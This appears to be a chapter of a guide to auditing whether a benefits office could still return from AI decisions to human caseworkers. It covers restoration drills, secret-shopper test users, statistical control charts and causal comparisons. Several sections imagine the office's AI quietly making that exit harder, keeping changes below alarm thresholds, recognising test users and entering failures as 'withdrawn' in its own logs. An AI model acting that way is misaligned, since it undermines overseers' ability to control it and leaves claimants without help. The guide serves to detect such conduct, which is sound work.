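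## Testing an option with drills and test users

Auditors can test an option most directly by using it and recording what happens. To test whether the benefits office can return to human decisions, they would run a restoration drill, in which staff carry out all or part of the return. To test the claimants' right to a caseworker, they would use test users, who ask for a caseworker as ordinary claimants would and don't reveal that they work for an auditor. A sludge audit maps the steps of such a process, while test users show how often people get through it.

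### How to run a restoration drill

1. Choose how much of the option to use. In a full drill, caseworkers would decide every claim. In a partial drill, the office might give 1,000 claims a week, a tenth of the total, to 20 of its 200 caseworkers. The auditor should pick the 20 at random, because managers may be tempted to send their best people.
2. Fix the success criteria beforehand. Here the 20 caseworkers must reach 800 decisions a week within 30 days, with an acceptable error rate. If nobody writes this down, managers can later describe a drill that took 33 days as a near success.
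3. Decide what help to allow. The office's rule is no AI help after the decision to return, so it has to cut off the 20 caseworkers' access to the AI, which is still deciding the other 9,000 claims. They also shouldn't borrow colleagues who would be busy in a real return.
4. Record the days, money and staff hours, and every step that people abandon or work around.
5. Return to normal service and record what that takes. The office should also agree in advance when to stop early, for example if 500 claims have waited more than two weeks.

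Outside help during a drill can hide a problem that would delay a real return. If some of the 20 caseworkers' accounts on the old claims system had expired, a technician from the AI's supplier could reopen them in an hour, and the office would pass the drill without learning that it depended on him.

Costs are harder to scale down than claims, because a claims system costs much the same for 20 users as for 200. The auditor should therefore list fixed costs separately instead of multiplying the drill's total by ten.

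### When hospitals go back to paper

Hospital staff have to work on paper whenever their records system fails. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a study in which one busy emergency department had 12 outages totalling 58 hours between May 2016 and December 2017, or roughly one every seven weeks, averaging about five hours each. Short outages can serve as drills if somebody records them, though they only test the first few hours of working on paper.

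*Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour outage in an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London. Under the unit's plan, staff would read an offline copy of the charts on any networked computer if the server failed, and print the charts from designated backup computers if the whole network failed. The unit switched to paper and kept its service going. But the network failed only in patches and the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out whether the network or the server was at fault. A drill that simulated a clean failure of either one would have prepared staff to switch to paper, but not to work out what had failed.

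*Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes an exercise at a German university hospital that simulated the first three days of a total computer failure. Staff first spent eight months examining every process that depended on computers and writing paper fallbacks where necessary. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computing centre then took part in the simulation while the hospital's crisis team directed the response. Eighty-five per cent of participants rated the exercise as useful, but a count of the tasks they completed on paper would have been stronger evidence.

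Real failures can last much longer than a drill. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that a successful cyberattack on a hospital causes more than 24 days of downtime and costs $10m on average. A three-day exercise can't show whether staff would still be coping in the third week. Attackers may also disable whatever staff would use to organise the fallback. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hospital network that lost its telephones, internet, email and patient records in October 2020. A drill in which everyone can still telephone the help desk would be too easy to test whether staff could cope with such an event.

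Staff still have extra work to do after the computers come back. When ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network in 2020, radiologists wrote their reports on paper and stored images on discs. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. *Cybersecurity of Hospitals* reports that after a similar attack in 2016, a hospital in Neuss, Germany, expected to need a few months to get back to its usual way of working. It had lost only a few hours of data but had a backlog of handwritten records to enter. The benefits office's budget for a drill should therefore include the cost of entering the drill's decisions into the AI's records.

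### Testing an exit from a technology supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks, insurers and other financial firms test a similar option. They must be able to leave technology suppliers that support critical or important functions without disrupting their business or harming service to clients. Their exit plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically" (text reproduced by Springlex, 2022). Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) summarises a more detailed regulation, which calls for plausible scenarios and for tests that consider unforeseen and persistent interruptions.

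DORA sets no single deadline for leaving an ICT provider. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* explains that the practical question is whether a firm can move without more disruption than the affected function can tolerate. It adds that legal teams often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable. A firm could discover this problem by having operations staff attempt a trial move within the time the contract allows.

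The word "sufficiently" is vague. One firm could talk through its plan in a meeting and call that a test, while another might move a copy of its data to a new supplier and run real work there for a week. An option-preservation mandate should specify which kind of test it requires.

### Doctors who are listed but unreachable

The largest body of evidence from test users comes from American health insurance. Insurers publish directories of in-network doctors, who have agreed to treat the insurer's members at set prices. A directory makes these doctors nominally available, and government agencies have several standards for checking whether they are practically available.

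New York State's standard is at least one dentist for every 2,000 people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, within 30 minutes by public transport. *How Phantom Networks, Provider Qualities, and Poverty Sway Medicaid Dental Care Access* checked the dentists listed in ten insurers' directories for Manhattan. The checks, which also excluded dentists who didn't treat adults, removed nearly 85 per cent of the supply, but Manhattan still met the standard. The standard is therefore a poor measure of how easily a patient can find a dentist, since an area can meet it with or without most of its listed dentists.

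Other standards limit waiting times. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) is the federal agency that oversees plans sold on the federally run insurance marketplaces. For these plans, its *Appointment Wait Time Guidance* sets limits of 10 business days for mental health care, 15 for routine primary care and 30 for non-urgent specialist care. Insurers must meet the limits at least 90 per cent of the time. They must also pay an outside firm to check this each year with "secret shoppers", callers who pose as patients. The calls run from January to May, according to Forvis Mazars' *FFE Appointment Wait Time Standards* (2026).

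In November 2026 the US Department of Labor published a secret-shopper survey of employer health plans. Callers tried to reach more than 27,000 doctors and other providers in 27 networks, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Trabajo de Estados Unidos advirtió que los seguros de* (2026). To pass, providers had to be reachable, confirm that they were in the network and have an appointment for a new patient within 30 days.

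| Type of care | Passed all three conditions | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical | 34% | 66% |
| Mental health and substance use | 26% | 74% |

The callers also found that 36 per cent of the directory information was wrong, so an audit based only on the listings would have made the networks look considerably better than they were. The combined measure is similar to the office's rule that a return must meet every limit in the same attempt.

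Investigators can also check records of care for listed providers who treated no patients from a plan. The federal health department's inspector general did this for mental health providers in ten counties across five states. In a year, 55 per cent of the providers listed by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for older and disabled people, had treated no plan members, compared with 28 per cent in Medicaid plans, Cronkite News (2025) reports. But a provider who treated no members may still have been available. The inspector general surveyed inactive providers and found that the plans should not have listed 72 per cent of them, according to National Law Review's *Directories on the Hook* (2026).

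A directory can become useless even if the insurer hides nothing. In *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy*, staff at the plans explain that doctors move offices without telling them, and one called it "near impossible" to keep the listings current.

Regulators are responding mainly by having the listings checked. On 20 October 2026 CMS proposed rules under which Medicare Advantage plans would verify most listings every 90 days and grade a random sample of their own directory from A to F. The public would see the grades from 2029. According to National Law Review, 90 per cent of the grade would depend on network membership, specialty and contact details, so a plan could get a good grade even if its doctors had long waiting lists. Comments are open until 15 December. The Department of Labor has also warned employers that they may break the law if they don't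 take steps to keep directories accurate (Mayer Brown, *DOL Issues Enforcement Alert Advising Plan Sponsors*, 2026).

CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) stopped requiring states that run their own marketplaces to set distance limits as strict as the federal ones. States will have to run secret-shopper surveys of Medicaid directories from July 2028, but TechTarget's *OIG* reports that the inspector general is concerned the surveys may have little effect without an enforceable accuracy standard.

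### How to run test users

For *Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona*, researchers telephoned 703 practices, posing as parents of children aged 3 and 10. They followed a script and recorded whether they got through, whether the practice took their insurance and new patients, and how long they would wait. A similar study, *Evaluating network adequacy of oral health services for children on Medicaid*, matched each dental practice with one Medicaid plan and one commercial plan, so that if only the Medicaid callers had to wait, a full schedule couldn't explain it.

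At the benefits office, the auditor would give each test user a realistic claim and a script, and randomly assign the day and method of contact. Some users would ask for a caseworker, while matched users with the same kind of claim would let the AI decide, which would show whether asking delays the payment. The auditor would define success beforehand, for example as a caseworker's decision within 15 working days. The definition also has to cover awkward cases. In the Medicaid surveys, for example, a video appointment counts only if the practice also offers one in person (Myers and Stauffer, 2024).

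A test of practical availability should count an unanswered call as a failure, because a patient who can't get through has no appointment, whoever is to blame. National Law Review points out that if a doctor who doesn't respond counts as an inaccurate listing, the insurer's grade partly measures how responsive doctors are. That objection is fair when the aim is to judge the insurer. The auditor can report unanswered calls separately and investigate their cause afterwards.

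Test users take up staff time that real claimants need, so they should withdraw their requests as soon as they have a result. They also submit invented claims to a public body, which may be illegal without written permission. If the auditor can't get permission, she could recruit real claimants and pay them to try the option.

### The newcomer test

In a newcomer test, competent outsiders try to rebuild a function using only its documents. Here, the outsiders would be caseworkers from another office. The auditor would first copy the manual and files, so that nobody can improve them during the test, and prepare a set of old claims, including rare kinds, with the decisions removed.

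The newcomers then work without access to the AI or the office's former staff. Anyone who gets stuck writes down what they were trying to do and which page didn't help, so the office knows what to fix. The auditor needs new people to test the corrected documents, because the first group now knows things that the documents may still leave out.

If the AI made the original decisions, marking the newcomers' answers against them would only test agreement with the AI. It would be better for two experienced caseworkers to decide each test claim independently and then discuss any differences. If they can't agree on many of the claims, the manual is probably unclear, and it would be unfair to fail newcomers for choosing either answer on those claims.

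### How many tests are enough

The benefits office wants its option to work at least nine times in ten. If the true success rate were 90 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, allowing no failures, the auditor needs enough drills to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4.

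She therefore needs 29 successful drills. The same calculation gives the lowest success rate that a shorter run would support.

| Drills, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5% |
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 | at least 90% |

One successful drill is therefore very weak evidence of reliability, although it shows that the return is possible. For the newcomer test, where the standard is four in five, 14 newcomers would all have to succeed.

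A rule that allows no failures can also fail a good office. An office with a true success rate of 95 per cent has only about a 23 per cent chance of 29 successes in a row. The auditor can allow one failure in 46 drills or two in 61 for the same confidence, but she must choose the rule in advance, because if she plans for 29, sees a failure and then carries on to 46, the office gets two chances to pass.

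Test users are cheaper than drills, so auditors can use enough of them to detect a decline. Suppose 90 per cent of claimants who asked used to get a caseworker, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall, which statisticians call the power of the test. The usual approximation for a one-sided test is

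*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power. With 69 test users, she would raise the alarm if 12 or more failed. That rule has a power of about 75 per cent when calculated exactly. Using 78 test users and raising the alarm at 13 or more failures would give her 80 per cent.

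Smaller falls take many more test users to detect, about 250 for a fall from 90 to 85 per cent. The formula treats the old rate of 90 per cent as known. If that rate came from a sample last year, the auditor would need about 157 test users in each year to detect the fall to 80 per cent. A sample of 69 test users drawn from all claimants would include only about seven from the worst-placed tenth, so that group needs a sample of its own.

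### Options that are rarely testable

The office can't hold 29 full drills of its return to human decisions, because they would take 812 days (28 days each) and cost $75m ($2.6m each). It can test the parts more often, but it then has to estimate how failures of the parts combine.

Suppose that tests give these success rates: 98 per cent for reopening the old system and exporting the files, 95 per cent for retraining, 96 per cent for approvals, and 97 per cent for getting other departments to cooperate. If the failures are independent, the whole return succeeds

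0.98 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.87,

or 87 per cent of the time. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 100 − 2 − 5 − 4 − 3 = 86 per cent, if no two parts ever fail together, to 95 per cent, the rate for the weakest part, if the failures overlap as much as possible. Since the office wants 90 per cent, tests of the parts can't settle whether it meets its standard, even if each rate is exactly right.

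The real success rate could also be below this range, because the office tested the parts in ordinary weeks. Suppose one return in four followed the collapse of the AI's supplier, and exporting the files then worked only half the time. Those returns would succeed about 44 per cent of the time if the failures were independent. The overall rate would be 0.75 × 87 + 0.25 × 44, or about 76 per cent. The auditor should ask why the office might need to return and repeat the tests under those conditions, for example with the supplier's staff unavailable.

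Separate tests also don't show when two tasks need the same person. A technician may pass separate tests on reopening the old system and connecting the payment system, but be unable to do both on the same day. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* studies a similar problem in hospitals. The simulation first sends patients through treatment one at a time, with every resource available to each, and then compares those times with the times when computers fail. The office could build a simple simulation from its drill records. It should also run at least one partial drill with all the parts together, because a simulation includes only the conflicts its builders thought of.

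### What paper reviews can do more cheaply

A document review costs far less than a drill, puts no claimant at risk, and can often show that an option is unavailable. For example, if the office has only 159 qualified caseworkers, a review is enough to show that it can't reach its service floor. A review can also cover events too dangerous or expensive to stage, and reveal that two plans rely on the same technician. But it is much weaker evidence that an option is available, because it can't catch an expired password or a doctor who never answers the telephone.

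Drills can do harm. If the AI makes errors in 1 per cent of claims and caseworkers in 5 per cent, a partial drill in which caseworkers decide 800 claims a week adds 32 weekly errors, some of which will leave people without money. The office could reduce the harm by having caseworkers decide copies of claims while the AI's decisions stand. But such a drill doesn't test the letters, payments and appeals that follow a decision, and caseworkers may take less care when their decisions have no effect.

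It is probably best to review the documents every few months, test the parts at least once a year, and run a yearly partial drill with real claims and a quick way to correct mistakes. A full drill seems worthwhile only if a failed return would badly hurt claimants, or if the partial drills keep revealing unexpected problems.

### Who should run the tests

The company that supplies the AI wants the office to pass, because it could lose the contract if the office fails, but it doesn't want leaving to become so easy that the office leaves. The office's managers may also want to pass, because they have told the ministry that the option is safe. Neither the company, the managers nor the AI should choose the participants, write the success criteria or mark the results.

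American rules offer two models for hiring testers. Marketplace insurers hire the firm that tests them, although it must be a separate company. For the Medicaid surveys, the state must hire a body independent of both the insurers and its own Medicaid agency, according to the regulation on eCFR, the government's online rulebook. The second model suits the benefits office better. The ministry could pay an outside auditor, provided the officials who chose the AI don't supervise the work.

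Even when the auditor is independent, the people being tested may know a test is coming. In *CMS secret shopper survey assessing appointment wait times launches soon*, the insurer Priority Health told doctors' offices about an upcoming survey and the limits they had to meet. Warning people may improve the service, but it makes the survey a poor guide to what patients find during the rest of the year. The auditor should tell one senior official that test users are coming, without giving dates. The AI might still recognise the test users.

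The auditor also needs her own list of what to test. *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined the lists of maternity providers that three large insurers sent to five states. About a quarter of the providers said they weren't in the network, and almost half were missing from the online directories that patients use. A regulator who used only those lists would have checked a different network from the one patients saw. At the benefits office, test users should start from the public website, and the auditor should draw her sample of caseworkers from the payroll, not from a list that the AI prepared.

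Her contract should cover a second round of testing, because people don't always fix the problems a test finds. Pennsylvania's insurance department commissioned secret-shopper surveys of more than 28,100 telephone calls, according to Spotlight PA (2025). BenefitsPRO (2024) reports that callers found 1,802 wrong listings in 2022 and that about 62 per cent were still wrong more than a year later. Of 5,170 wrong listings found in mid-2023, about 69 per cent were still wrong at the next check.

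## Detecting slow, targeted or disguised increases in exercise cost

An option can pass its yearly drill and still be getting harder to use. The drill may miss an increase in difficulty that is gradual, affects only a few people, or disappears during tests.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

Suppose the benefits office starts with 200 trained caseworkers, loses 2 per cent of those remaining each month and doesn't replace them. Four leave in the first month, and about three a month are leaving by the end of the year. After *n* months, 200 × 0.98ⁿ remain.

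| Month | Trained caseworkers | Change since the last quarterly audit | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | | |
| 3 | 188 | −6% | −6% |
| 6 | 177 | −6% | −11% |
| 9 | 167 | −6% | −17% |
| 12 | 157 | −6% | −22% |

An auditor who compares each quarter with the one before, and looks only for falls of 10 per cent or more, will never raise an alarm. But in month 12 the office will drop below the 160 caseworkers it needs to decide 8,000 claims a week. After two years it will have passed all eight audits and be down to 123 caseworkers.

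The remedy is to compare every result with a fixed baseline. Against a baseline of 200 caseworkers, the fall passes 10 per cent in month 6, when the office still has 177 and time to recruit more. If the office recalculated the baseline every year, it would fall along with the staff. The baseline should be a dated record of who could do the work and how well, and someone other than the AI should keep it.

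A fixed baseline can become outdated for good reasons. If the government abolished one benefit and claims fell by a third, the office would need fewer caseworkers. The drafters could then set a new baseline, but they should publish results against both the old and new ones for a year or two, so that nobody can use the change to hide a loss.

### Adding up small differences

The auditor can count caseworkers exactly, but many other measurements vary by chance. Suppose she times the export of a small, standard set of old claim files every week. The export takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes.

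Using a simple control chart, she would raise the alarm when a single result was more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means over 32 minutes. This works well for sudden breakdowns. But if the average rises by one standard deviation, to 24 minutes, only about one test in 44 will take more than 32 minutes, so she would typically wait most of a year to see one.

The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds such a rise much faster by adding up small differences. After each test, the auditor updates a running total:

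new total = max(0, old total + time − 22).

She raises the alarm when the total passes 20, which is five standard deviations. The 22 is halfway between the old average of 20 minutes and the 24-minute average she wants to detect. While exports average 20 minutes, a typical test lowers the total by 2, but the total can't fall below zero, so it mostly stays close to it. Once exports average 24 minutes, a typical test adds 2, so the total passes 20 after about ten tests.

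The table shows ten invented results after such a rise.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 26 | 19 | 29 | 23 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Running total | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 17 | 23 |

The total passes 20 at the tenth test, although no single export took more than 30 minutes.

The cumulative-sum chart achieves this extra speed with fewer false alarms. When nothing has changed, it gives about one every 930 tests, compared with about one every 740 for the simple chart. The simple chart catches large jumps slightly sooner, detecting a rise of four standard deviations in 1.2 tests on average, compared with 2 for the cumulative-sum chart. Both take little effort, so the auditor can run them together. These figures assume that results are independent and normally distributed. If one slow server affected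 several weeks in a row, false alarms would be more common.

Ten tests take ten weeks if the auditor tests weekly, but ten years if she relies on the yearly drill. She should chart things she can measure often, such as exports, caseworkers' speed on standard claims, or how long managers wait for an answer about the return.

An AI that knew the chart's settings could keep the rise small enough to avoid triggering the alarm for a long time. If the average export took 21 minutes, the alarm would take about 140 tests to go off. One extra minute does little harm, but if the auditor recalculated the normal time each year, the AI could add another minute every year. The chart therefore also needs a fixed baseline.

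### Increases that fall on a few people

Suppose 90 per cent of claimants who ask for a caseworker get one. The AI then makes the process much harder for the 5 per cent of claimants who are most likely to ask, and their success rate drops to 30 per cent. If the auditor tests claimants at random, the overall rate is

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87 per cent,

which looks like a bad month. To detect a fall from 90 to 87 per cent with the usual reliability, she would need about 670 randomly chosen test users. Even then she would learn only that something had become slightly worse.

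Five test users are usually enough if they all come from the affected group. Raising the alarm when three or more fail will catch the problem 84 per cent of the time, and will give a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time if the group's true success rate is still 90 per cent.

The affected group is hard to find because the AI may be better than the auditor at predicting who will ask. She can start with people who have complained, appealed or asked for a caseworker before. Her guess doesn't have to be very good. If only 40 per cent of the people she picks are in the affected group, their combined success rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 per cent, and she needs about 14 test users.

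A low success rate among users who have complained before might have an innocent cause, such as more complicated claims. The auditor can check by giving pairs of test users the same claim, with a past complaint on only one user's record. If the users with a complaint fail much more often, complicated claims can't explain the difference.

She should also be careful about testing many groups. If she tests 20, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. She can remove most false alarms by repeating the test with new people in any group that fails.

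Only a few managers can propose a return to human decisions, so the auditor can't sample them, but she can compare how the AI treats their different requests. If a manager gets a budget forecast in an hour but waits three weeks for an equally long report on the cost of returning to human decisions, the office should find out why.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Regulators traditionally measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers, and a driver followed a published schedule of speeds while the steering wheel hardly moved. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected these conditions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

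When the car's software detected conditions that matched an emissions test, it ran the pollution controls fully, and the car met the legal limit. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Under American law, such software is a defeat device.

The cars passed their laboratory tests for years. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The engineers reported in May 2014 that two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit on the road, a Jetta by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit.

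Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the difference, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator then tested updated cars and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. It had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. When the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it accepted that a 2014 software update, which it had presented as an improvement, had helped the cars to recognise tests from the angle of the steering wheel.

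The software came to light because the engineers compared results under two sets of conditions. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, since the cars would have passed those too. The engineers' measurements didn't show why the results differed, and regulators took another 16 months to get an admission.

### Making tests look like ordinary use

AI models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The benefits office's AI might recognise a test user from a newly opened account, an unusually tidy claim or a request made in the same month as last year's audit.

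The auditor can make the tests harder to spot by running them on random dates throughout the year, varying the wording of requests and using accounts with months of history. She should keep the list of test users on a computer the AI can't read. To check the disguise, she could give a different AI 50 test records mixed with 50 real ones and ask it to pick out the tests. If it sorted 80 of the 100 correctly, the office's own AI could probably do the same, and she would have to improve the disguise before relying on the results.

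She can't hide a full return to human decisions from the AI, because it stops receiving claims when the drill starts. But she can choose the date at random and announce it at the last moment. Otherwise the AI might schedule every refresher course for the month before the drill, and the caseworkers would perform better in the drill than they usually do. She can also test some stages without notice, for example by having a manager ask for the old claim files.

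Records of real attempts serve the same purpose as the road measurements. Suppose 90 of 100 test users get a caseworker, but only 70 of 100 real claimants do. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 31, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The real claimants may have had harder claims or less patience, so the auditor should compare people with similar claims and phone some of those who gave up to ask what stopped them.

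These records should come from systems the AI doesn't control, such as the telephone company's call records and the post room's register. If the AI kept the only log, it could enter every abandoned request as "withdrawn by claimant", and the log would show no failures.

### When fewer people use an option

A fall in requests for a caseworker could mean that claimants are happier with the AI or that asking has become harder. Companies and regulators have argued about a similar question under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

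In its response to the first review of the Act, Apple (2025) argued that the rate at which people use their new rights "should not and cannot serve as a valid measure of compliance". On this view, a company complies by letting people exercise their rights, whether or not they do. Apple also objected to the screen that asks iPhone users to pick a browser, arguing that it adds friction for everyone and doesn't reflect real demand. An earlier version of the phone's software had already let users change their default browser.

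Competitors complained of the platforms' delaying tactics, circumvention of the rules and user interface design, according to Agence Europe's *Direct competitors of digital giants criticise European Commission’s poor implementation of DMA*.

The browser screen is some evidence for their view. The European Commission notes that, according to Mozilla, use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the screen appeared. People could already have switched to Firefox, so low demand can't fully explain why so few had. But Mozilla has an interest in the figure, a doubling may be small if few people used Firefox before, and some users probably tapped a name without much thought.

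Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026), in *Assessing and Improving the DMA’s Impact*, agree with Apple that no particular level of use proves compliance. They would nevertheless require platforms to report how people respond to the new choices, and would keep these "output indicators" separate from market outcomes such as prices and market shares. They argue that platforms hold most of the data and won't volunteer figures that weaken their case. Some platforms told them in interviews that collecting such data wasn't their responsibility. (Apple, Google, Amazon and Mozilla were among the supporters of the project, as were several regulators.)

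Surveys don't easily settle the matter either. Apple quoted an article about a survey of 5,000 people by the research firm Nextrade Group, in which Europeans said their online experience had got worse since the Act. Feasey and colleagues criticise what seems to be the same survey because it apparently offered respondents only negative answers.

People may also not know they have an option. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), users and small businesses are often unaware of the opportunities the Digital Markets Act creates, and platforms' design choices can discourage people from finding and using alternatives.

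The benefits office can tell these explanations apart by counting people at each stage. Here are three ways the number of claimants who get a caseworker could halve, with invented figures per 10,000 claimants.

| | Last year | Fewer want one | Harder to finish | Harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know they can ask | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Start a request | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
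| Get a caseworker | 320 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Success rate of those who start | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate of test users | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Uptake, the number of people who end up with a caseworker, is the same in all three cases. The success rate among people who start shows that the form has become harder, but not that it has been hidden. Test users can detect both changes.

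Apple is therefore right that uptake alone doesn't measure compliance, but its objection doesn't apply to completion rates. For example, the share of people who gave up while installing Epic's app store covered only people who had already chosen to install it.

If the test users still succeed and fewer claimants ask, demand has probably fallen. The auditor should then read what the AI has been telling claimants about caseworkers. If its messages have exaggerated the delays, the fall in demand isn't evidence that claimants are content.

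### Finding out whether the AI is the cause

The office should start repairing an option as soon as it fails, whatever the cause. But it needs to know whether the AI is responsible, because that affects which repair is right and whether the office should keep using the AI.

One way to find out is to introduce changes at different times in different places. Suppose a ministry draws lots among ten offices due to receive a new version of the AI, so that five get it in January and the other five in April. In March, the auditor compares how often test users get a caseworker in each group.

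| | December | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five offices with the new version | 88% | 76% | −12 points |
| Five offices still waiting | 87% | 83% | −4 points |

Something other than the new version, perhaps winter illness among the staff, lowered the rate at the offices still waiting for it. If it affected all ten offices equally, the new version accounts for the remaining 8 points. The evidence that the new version lowered the rate is stronger if the five largest falls all happened at the five offices that had it. There are 252 ways to choose five offices from ten, so the draw would produce that pattern by luck only once in 252 times. The evidence is stronger still if the other five offices have a similar fall after April.

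This works only if the offices are fairly separate. If caseworkers at the waiting offices help the others with their backlog, both groups will get worse and the comparison will understate the harm. The ministry also loses its comparison in April, so it might keep one or two offices on the old version for longer. Claimants at those offices would then wait longer for any improvements.

To measure what the office has lost by using any AI, rather than one version instead of another, the auditor needs to compare it with an office that never adopted one. If such an office started with 200 caseworkers and lost 1 per cent of those remaining each month, it would have 177 after a year, compared with 157 at the benefits office. About 23 of the 43 caseworkers who left the benefits office would therefore probably have left anyway. The other 20 may have left because of the AI, but the offices weren't randomly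 assigned to use it. The benefits office may have adopted the AI because its caseworkers were already leaving quickly. The auditor can check staff records from before the AI arrived to see whether they were.

An office with no comparison site can vary the AI's role over time. For example, staff could write to claimants in 26 randomly chosen weeks of the year and the AI in the other 26. If more claimants completed their requests in the staff weeks, the AI's letters would be one reason requests go unfinished.

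### What should trigger an inquiry

The office should decide before the first audit which results will lead to action. If an auditor sets the limits after seeing the results, the office's managers or its AI supplier could complain that the standard kept changing. Apple made this complaint, fairly or not, about the Digital Markets Act. It said the European Commission kept changing its view of what the law required, then fined the company for a period when that view was still evolving.

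| Result | First check | Repair if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 180 trained caseworkers | Compare the payroll with recent test scores | Recruit, and stop leaving posts vacant |
| Export chart passes its limit | Repeat the export several times that week | Restore the old priority for export jobs |
| Three of five test users with past complaints fail | Send five new test users | Have staff handle these requests |
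| Real claimants succeed much less often than test users | Telephone people who gave up | Remove the step that stopped them |

The first check after an alarm should take little time and effort because some alarms will be false. An office with 20 weekly charts runs 1,040 tests a year and should expect about one false alarm in that time even if nothing changes.

### Who must prove what

The auditor should have to show that the exercise cost has risen past the agreed level, but not that anyone intended the increase. After that, it seems reasonable to make the people responsible for the AI justify any obstacle they want to keep, because they have the records and can change the system.

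The Digital Markets Act similarly requires platforms to demonstrate that they comply. Apple restricted how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that in April 2025 the Commission found Apple had failed to show that its restrictions were necessary and proportionate, and fined it €500m. Apple has appealed.

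This arrangement can be unfair to a supplier that did nothing wrong but can't prove it. The office can reduce the unfairness by requiring stronger proof for more serious consequences. An unexplained increase should be enough to require a repair. Before the office ends the contract or accuses the supplier of deception, it should need positive evidence, such as a randomised comparison or a record of the AI treating matched test users differently. The AI's explanation of its own conduct should carry little weight, for or against the supplier, unless someone can check it.

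### Repairing the option

Removing the cause of a problem doesn't always restore the option. If the AI has been recommending that the office leave posts vacant, the managers can reject its next recommendation in a minute, but they will still be short of caseworkers.

The European Commission ordered Apple to remove the existing restrictions and to avoid any conduct with an equivalent object or effect, Commission records show. The benefits office needs a similar condition in case its AI replaces one obstacle with another. If the managers speed up the export of old files, they should also check whether approvals have slowed. If a second obstacle appears soon after they remove the first, they should take the whole process away from the AI.

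Cooperation can make formal penalties unnecessary. In a separate case that the Commission opened in 2024, Apple improved its browser choice screen and made it easier to change other default settings and remove its own apps. The Commission closed the case in April 2025 without finding a breach, but it continues to monitor the changes. Even with Apple's cooperation, the case took about a year, and a benefits office with a 30-day limit could not wait nearly that long. The office should therefore begin repairs as soon as the first check confirms a problem, while the inquiry into the cause continues.

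How early the alarm goes off should depend on how long repairs take. Suppose it takes four months to recruit and train a caseworker. If the office starts recruiting in month 6, when it has 177 caseworkers, the first recruits will be ready in month 10, when 163 of the original caseworkers remain. If it waits until month 9, they won't be ready until month 13, when only 154 remain and the office has already fallen below its floor. Once it is back at 180, it will need three to four new caseworkers a month to stay there if 2 per cent keep leaving each month.

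The auditor should confirm the repair by repeating the failed test, with new test users if the test involved users. Volkswagen said its recall had fixed the cars, and regulators found otherwise only because they measured the emissions again.

If the repairs don't work and the number of caseworkers keeps falling, the managers can return to human decisions, at a cost of $2.6m and with more errors than the AI makes, or tell the ministry and claimants that the office is giving up the option. They need to choose while the office still has at least 160 people who can do the work, because with fewer it can't return and meet its service floor.
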